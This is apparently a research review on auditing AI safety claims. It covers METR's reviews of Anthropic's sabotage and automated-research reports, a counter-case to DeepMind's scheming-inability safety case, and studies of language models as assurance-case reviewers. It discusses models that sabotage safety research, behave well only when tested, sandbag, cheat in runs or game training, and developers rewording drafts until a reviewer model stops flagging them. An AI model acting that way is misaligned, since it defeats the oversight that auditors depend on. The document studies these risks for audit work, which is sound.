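METR sent Anthropic a draft list of objections on 25 March and finished two versions of its review on 27 April. The first covers the report as it stood then. The second assumes that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the survey had used to describe the improvements in tools but the report had dropped. A model that can't replace a researcher with modest improvements in tools might still do so with large ones. The second version leaves out one significant and one minor issue, but neither correction adds evidence, and METR's overall verdict is the same in both. METR recommends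 reading the first version.

### What private answers changed in the sabotage review

METR had already reviewed a longer Anthropic report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organisations that use it, for example by weakening safety research or hiding flaws in code. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), finished in March, the reviewers similarly agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several steps of the argument were weak. They would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks.

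METR's main doubt was about the tests of Opus 4.6's behaviour. Many used artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested. METR was therefore uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from its testers. Its own measurements of how long a task each model could complete added to the doubt. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the set-ups and checks for cheating differed.

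The staff survey was also part of this argument. In March, METR was very unsure how much the follow-up had influenced the five people who changed their answers, because it had no detailed account of the follow-up. The summaries it later received reduced that worry.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers sometimes weakened METR's objections. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic disclosed a new gap, which was that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but added that people had done a basic check of those tasks. After learning this and other details, METR reduced its objection from significant to minor.

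In another answer, Anthropic revealed that its experiments on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had problems with their method, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and found that they had little influence on its conclusions. Most of what METR gained from private access came from asking questions.

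In return for this access, Anthropic could veto publication of either review, although METR hopes to limit this power in future to removing sensitive details. Anthropic requested no removals from the April review, and METR reworded one minor point in the March one.

### Building the opposite case

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro is easier to analyze because it is a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It concerns scheming, a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it with little input from DeepMind in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months.

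Let $H$ mean that the model causes severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it is as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to act on them. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it can't cause severe harm. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

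The reviewers challenged the first premise by looking for severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both were accidents, but ordinary checks that can miss an innocent mistake might also miss a deliberate one that looks innocent.

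How much this damages the premise depends on what "severe" means. DeepMind's safety case doesn't define it, so the reviewers set their own threshold for financial harm, at losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The CrowdStrike losses exceed that, but the Knight Capital losses do not. In other work, DeepMind describes severe harm as enough to "significantly harm humanity", and both examples might not meet that standard.

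The reviewers could identify one fault without outside examples. DeepMind labels its evidence that humans under normal oversight can't cause severe harm as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

For the second premise, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Suppose a model without stealth ability would fail the stealth tests 95% of the time, and a model with it would fail only 20% of the time. A failure would then be nearly five times as likely (0.95/0.20) from a model without the ability. But a capable model may fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging raised its failure rate to 70%, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 (0.95/0.70), and a failure would be very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

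These figures are invented, and Barrett and colleagues considered such numbers too subjective to include in their main findings. They also rated the evidence in words, as moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth abilities of top humans on DeepMind's tasks and weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They gave the same two ratings for situational awareness. The two reviewers who did this found it forced them to examine the evidence closely, but the output was not directly useful.

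The team then built three counter-cases, arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model. They brainstormed possible objections, chose the most promising three, and set out the claims and evidence for each as carefully as a safety case should:

- **The tests can't carry the conclusion.** They cover a narrow range of tasks, DeepMind has not excluded sandbagging, and a model may behave differently with the tools and accumulated context of real use.
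- **Human oversight may fail.** AI systems can produce more work than people can check, and tired or rushed reviewers tend to trust it.
- **Testing the model is not enough.** In industries such as aviation and medical devices, regulators also expect evidence about how an organisation builds and manages its products.

A counter-case combines separate defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a step in a safety case. It also counteracts people's tendency to look for evidence that supports their own arguments.

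The method can introduce its own bias, because Barrett and colleagues set out to show that the system was not safe. They did not try the method on a sound safety case, so its false-positive rate is unknown. They also judged DeepMind's safety case by the standard for deployment decisions, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one or meant it as research. Some of the missing documents, such as a full hazard analysis, may exist but not have been published.

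### How often published claims have support

Detailed reviews cover only a few documents. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on policy guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The claims came from 68 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models.

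| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The scale measures whether people can verify a claim, not whether the evidence supports it. A claim would score badly if the developer kept excellent evidence private, and it might score well if the evidence were fully documented but too weak to support it. Model cards range from a few lines to long reports, so these percentages may not apply to the largest developers' long risk reports.

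A smaller study of leading model developers had similar results. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21% using the information released with them. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions, and no access to the material needed for verification.

### What a reviewer needs to find each fault

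The nine issues in METR's first review of the automated R&D section can be sorted by what someone would need in order to notice them.

| Issue | METR's severity | Needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The argument addresses only full automation | Significant | The text |
| Nothing shows that AI research is a good proxy | Significant | The text |
| A "no" could mean any chance up to 50% | Significant | The text, which gives the 50% threshold |
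| Only 16 people answered | Minor | The text |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do | Significant | Expertise in measuring AI's effects |
| The follow-up may have influenced answers | Minor | Expertise in surveys, and the system card |
| A missing answer counted as a "no" | Significant | Private evidence |
| The survey's wording leaned towards "no" | Minor | Private evidence |
| The report dropped the word "modest" | Minor | Private evidence |

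A well-informed reader, or an automated reviewer of safety arguments, could therefore have found six of the nine from public documents, including four of the five significant ones. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the classification is rough. For example, METR had the questionnaire when it objected to the 50% threshold, and noticing that partial automation could be dangerous takes some knowledge of AI research.

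Reviewers find poor emphasis as well as gaps in the argument. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that, in outside tests, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic reported this result, but under a reassuring headline, much as a medical abstract with spin plays down a disappointing trial.

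Expert reviewers can spot when a test makes it too easy for a model to fail. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which used only public evidence, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably could not replace rare expertise in designing new chemical or biological weapons. But its reviewers estimate that human participants in one biology task had two to ten times the model's resources, so a poor score by the model might partly reflect that difference. They also note that only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

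In August, Anthropic disclosed a fault that even an expert could not have found by reading its February report. The report describes filters that block dangerous biological information, with exemptions for a life-sciences company, US government users with security clearance, and a few hundred others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters had not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. To discover this, an outside reviewer would have needed records of where the filters were running, or a truthful answer from someone who had checked. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* includes secure access to private information in its definition of an audit.

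## What models can add to an audit of AI safety claims

Even an auditor with private access has to read the developer's report and work out which of its claims the evidence supports. Language models could do some of that work. So far, engineers have tried them mostly on safety arguments for cars, medical devices and other machines. Those arguments have the same parts as safety arguments about AI models.

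### The parts of a safety case

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical safety case for an AI model that criminals might use in cyberattacks. Part of the case concerns how quickly the developer could withdraw the model.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The developer will take the model offline within a day of learning that it is unsafe. |
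| Evidence | The developer tested its emergency procedure successfully. |
| Argument | The test resembled a real emergency, so its result applies to one. |
| Defeater | Under commercial pressure, managers may not follow the procedure. |

This defeater is "undercutting" because it casts doubt on the step from the evidence to the claim. The test may have gone perfectly and still reveal little about a real emergency. An "undermining" defeater casts doubt on the evidence itself, for example by showing that someone stopped the clock too early. A "rebutting" defeater is direct evidence against the claim, such as a past emergency in which the shutdown took three days. If that evidence comes from outside the report, it bears on whether the claim is true, but the report's own evidence may still support the claim.

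Small doubts add up when a conclusion needs every step to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues looked at a fragment of the case with seven parts. If doubts about the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each part:

$$0.993^7 \approx 0.95 \qquad\qquad 0.95^7 \approx 0.70$$

With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the whole falls to 70%. An auditor who overlooks one weak step can therefore be far too confident in the conclusion.

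### Automated reviews of assurance cases

An assurance case is an argument that a system is safe, secure or reliable, so a safety case is one kind of assurance case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases, including one for a painkiller pump and one for the path-prediction software in a self-driving system. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are all old now. Each model reviewed every case separately against each of four criteria, using three prompts and running each prompt five times, for a total of 960 reviews.

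One of the researchers then scored every review from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the range of the four models' average scores with the most detailed prompt, which gave step-by-step instructions and a worked example.

| Criterion | What the reviewer checks | How informative | How useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Which evidence belongs to which claim | 1.25 to 1.50 | 2.80 to 3.50 |
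| Form | Circular arguments, claims without evidence, repeated labels | 1.30 to 2.05 | 1.90 to 3.50 |
| Clarity | Whether the wording is complete and unambiguous | 1.20 to 1.70 | 3.00 to 3.90 |
| Criticism | Whether the premises are enough to justify the conclusion | 1.10 to 1.30 | 3.00 to 3.55 |

The models' reviews were detailed but only moderately useful. The gap was wide for criticism, the criterion closest to appraisal, where their scores were almost perfect for information but middling for usefulness. Three of the four models were most useful on form, and some of that work, such as finding repeated labels, can be done without a language model.

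Two of the cases contained known faults. The case for the painkiller pump gives no evidence for its claim that the danger of overdose has been dealt with. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this gap and suggested adding test results. Gemini also flagged it, but wrongly reported missing evidence for a second claim with the same label. All four models sometimes missed claims that had no support at all, although this should be the easiest failure of support to find.

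Yu and colleagues did not calculate detection rates, because they had no public reference reviews to compare with. They could still have counted how many of the known faults each model found. They report only that the models consistently found at least half of the repeated labels. One person scored all 960 reviews, so the scores may also reflect that person's taste.

The models also scored the cases themselves. Their average scores were all between 2.5 and 3.75 out of 5, but their agreement beyond chance was close to zero (kappas of −0.16 to 0.15). These kappas probably exaggerate the disagreement, because most scores were similar and the statistic counts a 3 and a 4 as disagreeing as much as a 1 and a 5. Even so, an auditor would learn little from a single score.

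These cases were also small, with 24 to 76 elements each. According to Yu and colleagues, the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Even in the small cases, the models wrongly flagged referenced documents as problems because nobody had supplied them. An auditor who gives a model only a system card should expect the same mistake.

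### Listing doubts for people to examine

A model can also suggest defeaters and leave people to judge them. *CoDefeater* (2024) proposed this because finding defeaters otherwise depends on experts' judgment and experience. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, adds that this is one of the safer uses of a model that makes things up. Checking an invented defeater wastes an engineer's time, but that is less harmful than an invented assurance that could hide a danger. This use is safer only if engineers keep looking for defeaters themselves. If they treat the model's list as complete, its omissions create false confidence.

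Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters, which are possible objections to an argument. About 52% stated concretely what the problem was, where it was in the argument and why it mattered, and only about 5% could not be fixed. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool on assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in that study came only from the model and about 23% only from people. Nobody knew how many real weaknesses the cases had, so the study gives no detection rate.

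Experts disagree about which defeaters are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) compared two reviewers' scores for the same set. One defeater, which pointed out that the safety of CERN's particle collider relied entirely on one system for detecting stray beams, got full marks for stating what the problem was and where, but only half marks for why it mattered. In the two cases studied, the reviewers' kappas were 0.33 and 0.44 on "where", but 0.15 and −0.02 on "why". They agreed much less about the quality of a defeater's reasoning, which an auditor needs to decide how much the problem matters.

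Rohlinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to score the defeaters and report an average of 0.84 on a measure that combines precision and recall. They trained it on the defeaters that the two reviewers had scored alike, so it may be least reliable on those they scored differently, where auditors would most want help.

### NASA's objections

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who work on aircraft safety at NASA, looked for scientific evidence behind the enthusiasm for such tools. They found 14 works, only eight of which described a test of whether the idea works. They conclude that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy".

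Four of the works tested models on the notation of assurance cases, for example by asking how many kinds of element it has. The answers are in online manuals, and someone who knows them may still be unable to judge an argument. Six works checked whether a model could reproduce parts of arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one, a model's output fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters for an argument about CERN's collider. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples were published before the models' training data was collected, so the models may have memorized them. Most of the examples were also small academic ones that left out much of what real certification requires.

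Graydon and Lehman's broader objection is that a tool changes the work of the people who use it. Supervising a model's output is a different task from examining an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. A reviewer who receives a list of doubts may think less hard about the argument. Graydon and Lehman also want a fairer comparison, between models and a printed checklist of common patterns of doubt. If models have merely learned those patterns, the checklist might help people as much and cost less. Barrett, Fox and colleagues provide such a checklist, which includes checking whether a key term keeps the same meaning throughout the safety case.

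The critique dates from May 2025 and covers models weaker than today's. Its objection about supervision still applies to better models and may be more serious for them, because people have less reason to stay alert when a tool is usually right. Yu and colleagues' later study does not resolve it, since nobody in the study used the reviews to make a decision.

### Few tests on AI safety arguments

Only one of the tests described here gave a model a safety argument about a general-purpose AI model. Barrett, Fox and colleagues asked 50 simulated experts how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in their hypothetical cyberattack case was right. The experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They gave estimates in up to five rounds and saw a summary of one another's answers after each round.

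The panel put seven of the defeaters at 62% to 73%, and the remaining one, that a model might scheme and get around its fine-tuning, at 19%. When the researchers repeated the procedure ten times, each estimate typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points. This consistency is unsurprising when every expert is the same model, and it doesn't show that the estimates are right. The researchers had first tried the panel on 100 forecasting questions, and its probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of a well-known forecasting site. But predicting events is a different skill from judging an argument. The panel also didn't have to find any weaknesses, because people had already written the defeaters.

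### How much reading a model could save

The strongest reason to use models is the amount of text to audit. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues traced the claims in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card by hand, linking 74 claims to 22 requirements that the card implies but does not state. Of these claims, 29 concerned a single requirement, about biological and chemical dangers. For emotional dependence on the model, the card describes plans for research but no measurable behaviour.

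Three people met for about ten hours in total to agree on the claims, or 30 hours of work if all three attended throughout. That is about 24 minutes per claim. The GPT-5 card has about 60 pages, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200. At the same pace per page, agreeing on the claims in the longer card would take about 33 hours of meetings, or 100 hours of work, before anyone checked whether the evidence was adequate.

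A model could produce a first version of such a map in minutes, with each claim next to the passages offered as evidence. It could also flag claims without evidence, or compare the card with the developer's previous one and list any tests missing from the new one. People can check this output quickly because each entry points to a place in the text. Khuu and colleagues chose not to use language models because they considered them too imprecise and too likely to make things up. Their list of 74 claims would be a good reference for testing whether that is still true.

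### What a flag is worth

Suppose a safety report makes 200 claims, and its evidence doesn't support ten of them. A model reviews each claim, catches 70% of the unsupported ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These rates are invented, but they are fairly close to the best results on detecting errors planted in research papers. Most of those planted errors were wrong details rather than claims the evidence didn't support.

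| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsupported claims** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Supported claims** | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| **Total** | 26 | 174 | 200 |

Of the 26 flags, 7 are right, or 27%, whereas an auditor who picked claims at random would find a fault in only 5% of them. If a person needs 24 minutes to check a claim, checking the 26 flagged claims would take about ten hours and find 7 of the 10 faults, while checking all 200 claims would take 80 hours.

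The unflagged claims are a bigger problem. Each has only a 1.7% chance of being unsupported (3 out of 174), which seems reassuring. But if the model's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten faults is

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

Resolving every flag will almost certainly still leave an unsupported claim in the report. An auditor who checks 30 of the 174 unflagged claims at random has only about a 44% chance of finding at least one of the three remaining faults. It makes more sense for people to read the claims that the safety conclusion most depends on, whether or not the model flagged them.

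### Evidence that never reaches the page

A report can support every claim it makes and still leave out a test result that would have changed its conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that public information rarely reveals whether a developer has softened or withheld bad results. Reading the report more carefully can't solve this problem. A third of the faults METR found in Anthropic's argument about automated research required private evidence to identify. A model that notices a missing test can tell the auditor what to ask for, but it can't supply the result.

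Models might also help auditors with private material. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive for a developer to share directly. The auditors would need to choose the model and confirm that it received the complete records. Otherwise the developer could control the summary by choosing which records the model received.

Developers can also write for the reviewer. If a developer knows which model the auditors use, it can run that model on its drafts and revise them until the flags disappear. Sometimes the revision will add evidence or narrow the claim, which is a good outcome. But rewording is cheaper. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of flagging each new wording of an unsupported claim, independently of the others. After five wordings, the chance that at least one has got through is

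$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

A writer can do this without intending to deceive anyone, by rewording a sentence until the software stops flagging it. AI reviewers have given higher scores to papers after a language model changed only their style. Such gains would be smaller if the verdict depended mainly on the evidence. Auditors can make it harder to reword a document for a better verdict by keeping their prompts and choice of models private.

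### Judging a model from the same family

Developers already use their older models to assess new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic says it had Opus 4.7 summarise the new model's training transcripts and score how well the new model followed the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave.

A model judging work by its own family might favour it, which researchers call self-preference. It might also miss a mistake because it would have made the same one, which is a shared blind spot. Anthropic checked for self-preference by testing whether the judge gave higher scores to work labelled as Claude's, and concluded that this was not a large influence. The check can't detect shared blind spots, because a judge may find a bad argument convincing even when it doesn't know who wrote it.

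Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a nearly final draft of the system card, with access to internal staff discussions. Mythos Preview found the draft mostly accurate and suggested three improvements. One was to acknowledge that no test covered "training-gaming", in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. Another was to confirm that a statement about late training applied to the released version. Both are good points for an auditor to raise, and the first concerns an omission, a kind of fault that models missed in psychology papers. The suggestions don't show how many faults Mythos Preview missed, or whether a model from another company would have noticed different ones.

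How much a second model adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table applies the same invented rates to the 200 claims and counts a claim as flagged if either model flags it.

| Reviewers | Unsupported claims found | Unsupported claims missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Two models with identical errors | 7 | 3 | 19 |
| Two models with independent errors | 9.1 | 0.9 | 36.1 |

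Two models with identical errors are no better than one, though their agreement may look like confirmation. If their errors were independent, adding the second model would cut misses by more than two thirds but nearly double the false flags. Real pairs will fall somewhere between these cases. Even models from different companies may learn from much the same text. When three such models scored conference abstracts, they agreed with one another far more than with people. An auditor should therefore measure how much two models' misses overlap before relying on the second.

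### An audit procedure

The weaknesses described so far suggest a procedure for auditors who want to use models:

1. Experts plant known faults in copies of the report. These should include missing evidence and conclusions that go too far, as well as wrong numbers. The auditors run each model on the copies to measure its detection rate.
2. The auditors include sound documents to measure how often each model raises false alarms. Faultless safety reports may be hard to find, but experts could take a section of a real one and narrow its claims until the evidence supports them.
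3. Each model reviews the real report, matches every claim to its evidence and lists its doubts. The auditors then delete the evidence it cited and ask again, and a person checks any claim that it still accepts.
4. The auditors ask about the most important claims in neutral wording and in wordings that suggest opposite answers, and repeat each version in separate conversations.
5. At least one of the models comes from a company other than the developer under audit.
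6. People examine the flags, read the most important claims for themselves, ask the developer for missing evidence and decide.

Researchers have tested versions of most of these steps, but on other kinds of document.

| Step | Closest test so far | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant faults | Research papers, mostly with wrong details | How many unsupported conclusions models would find |
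| Include sound documents | Unaltered research papers | How many false alarms a long safety report would produce |
| Remove cited evidence | Short passages, with small or older models | Whether the method works when evidence is spread over 200 pages |
| Ask in opposing wordings | Abstracts of medical trials | How far wording shifts verdicts on safety claims |
| Use unrelated models | Psychology papers, where several systems together caught more errors than the best one alone | How many of the extra flags were false |
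| Leave the decision to people | Eight practitioners who chose among generated defeaters | Whether their final judgments improved |

Auditors need to plant many faults to measure a model's detection rate precisely. If a model finds 14 out of 20, its measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it finds 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60–78%. Few reports have room for 100 separate faults, so the auditors would have to spread them over many copies of one report or over several reports.

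Auditors also need to keep track of what happens to each doubt. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for this, based on a survey of 46 papers. The record covers who or what raised the doubt, the reasons for it, which part of the system it affects, how it was resolved and what risk remains. It also keeps rejected doubts and the replies to them, so a later auditor could see whether anyone had examined a model's objection before rejecting it. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help reviewers.

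A direct test of the whole procedure would measure how well people perform with it, as Graydon and Lehman recommend. Researchers could plant faults in a safety report, randomly assign teams of auditors to work with a model's list of doubts, a printed checklist or neither, and give every team the same amount of time. They would compare how many faults each team found, how many sound claims it rejected and whether it reached the right overall verdict. They should also separately compare how many of the faults missing from the model's list each team found. If the teams with the list found fewer of those faults than the other teams, the model would have made them less careful.
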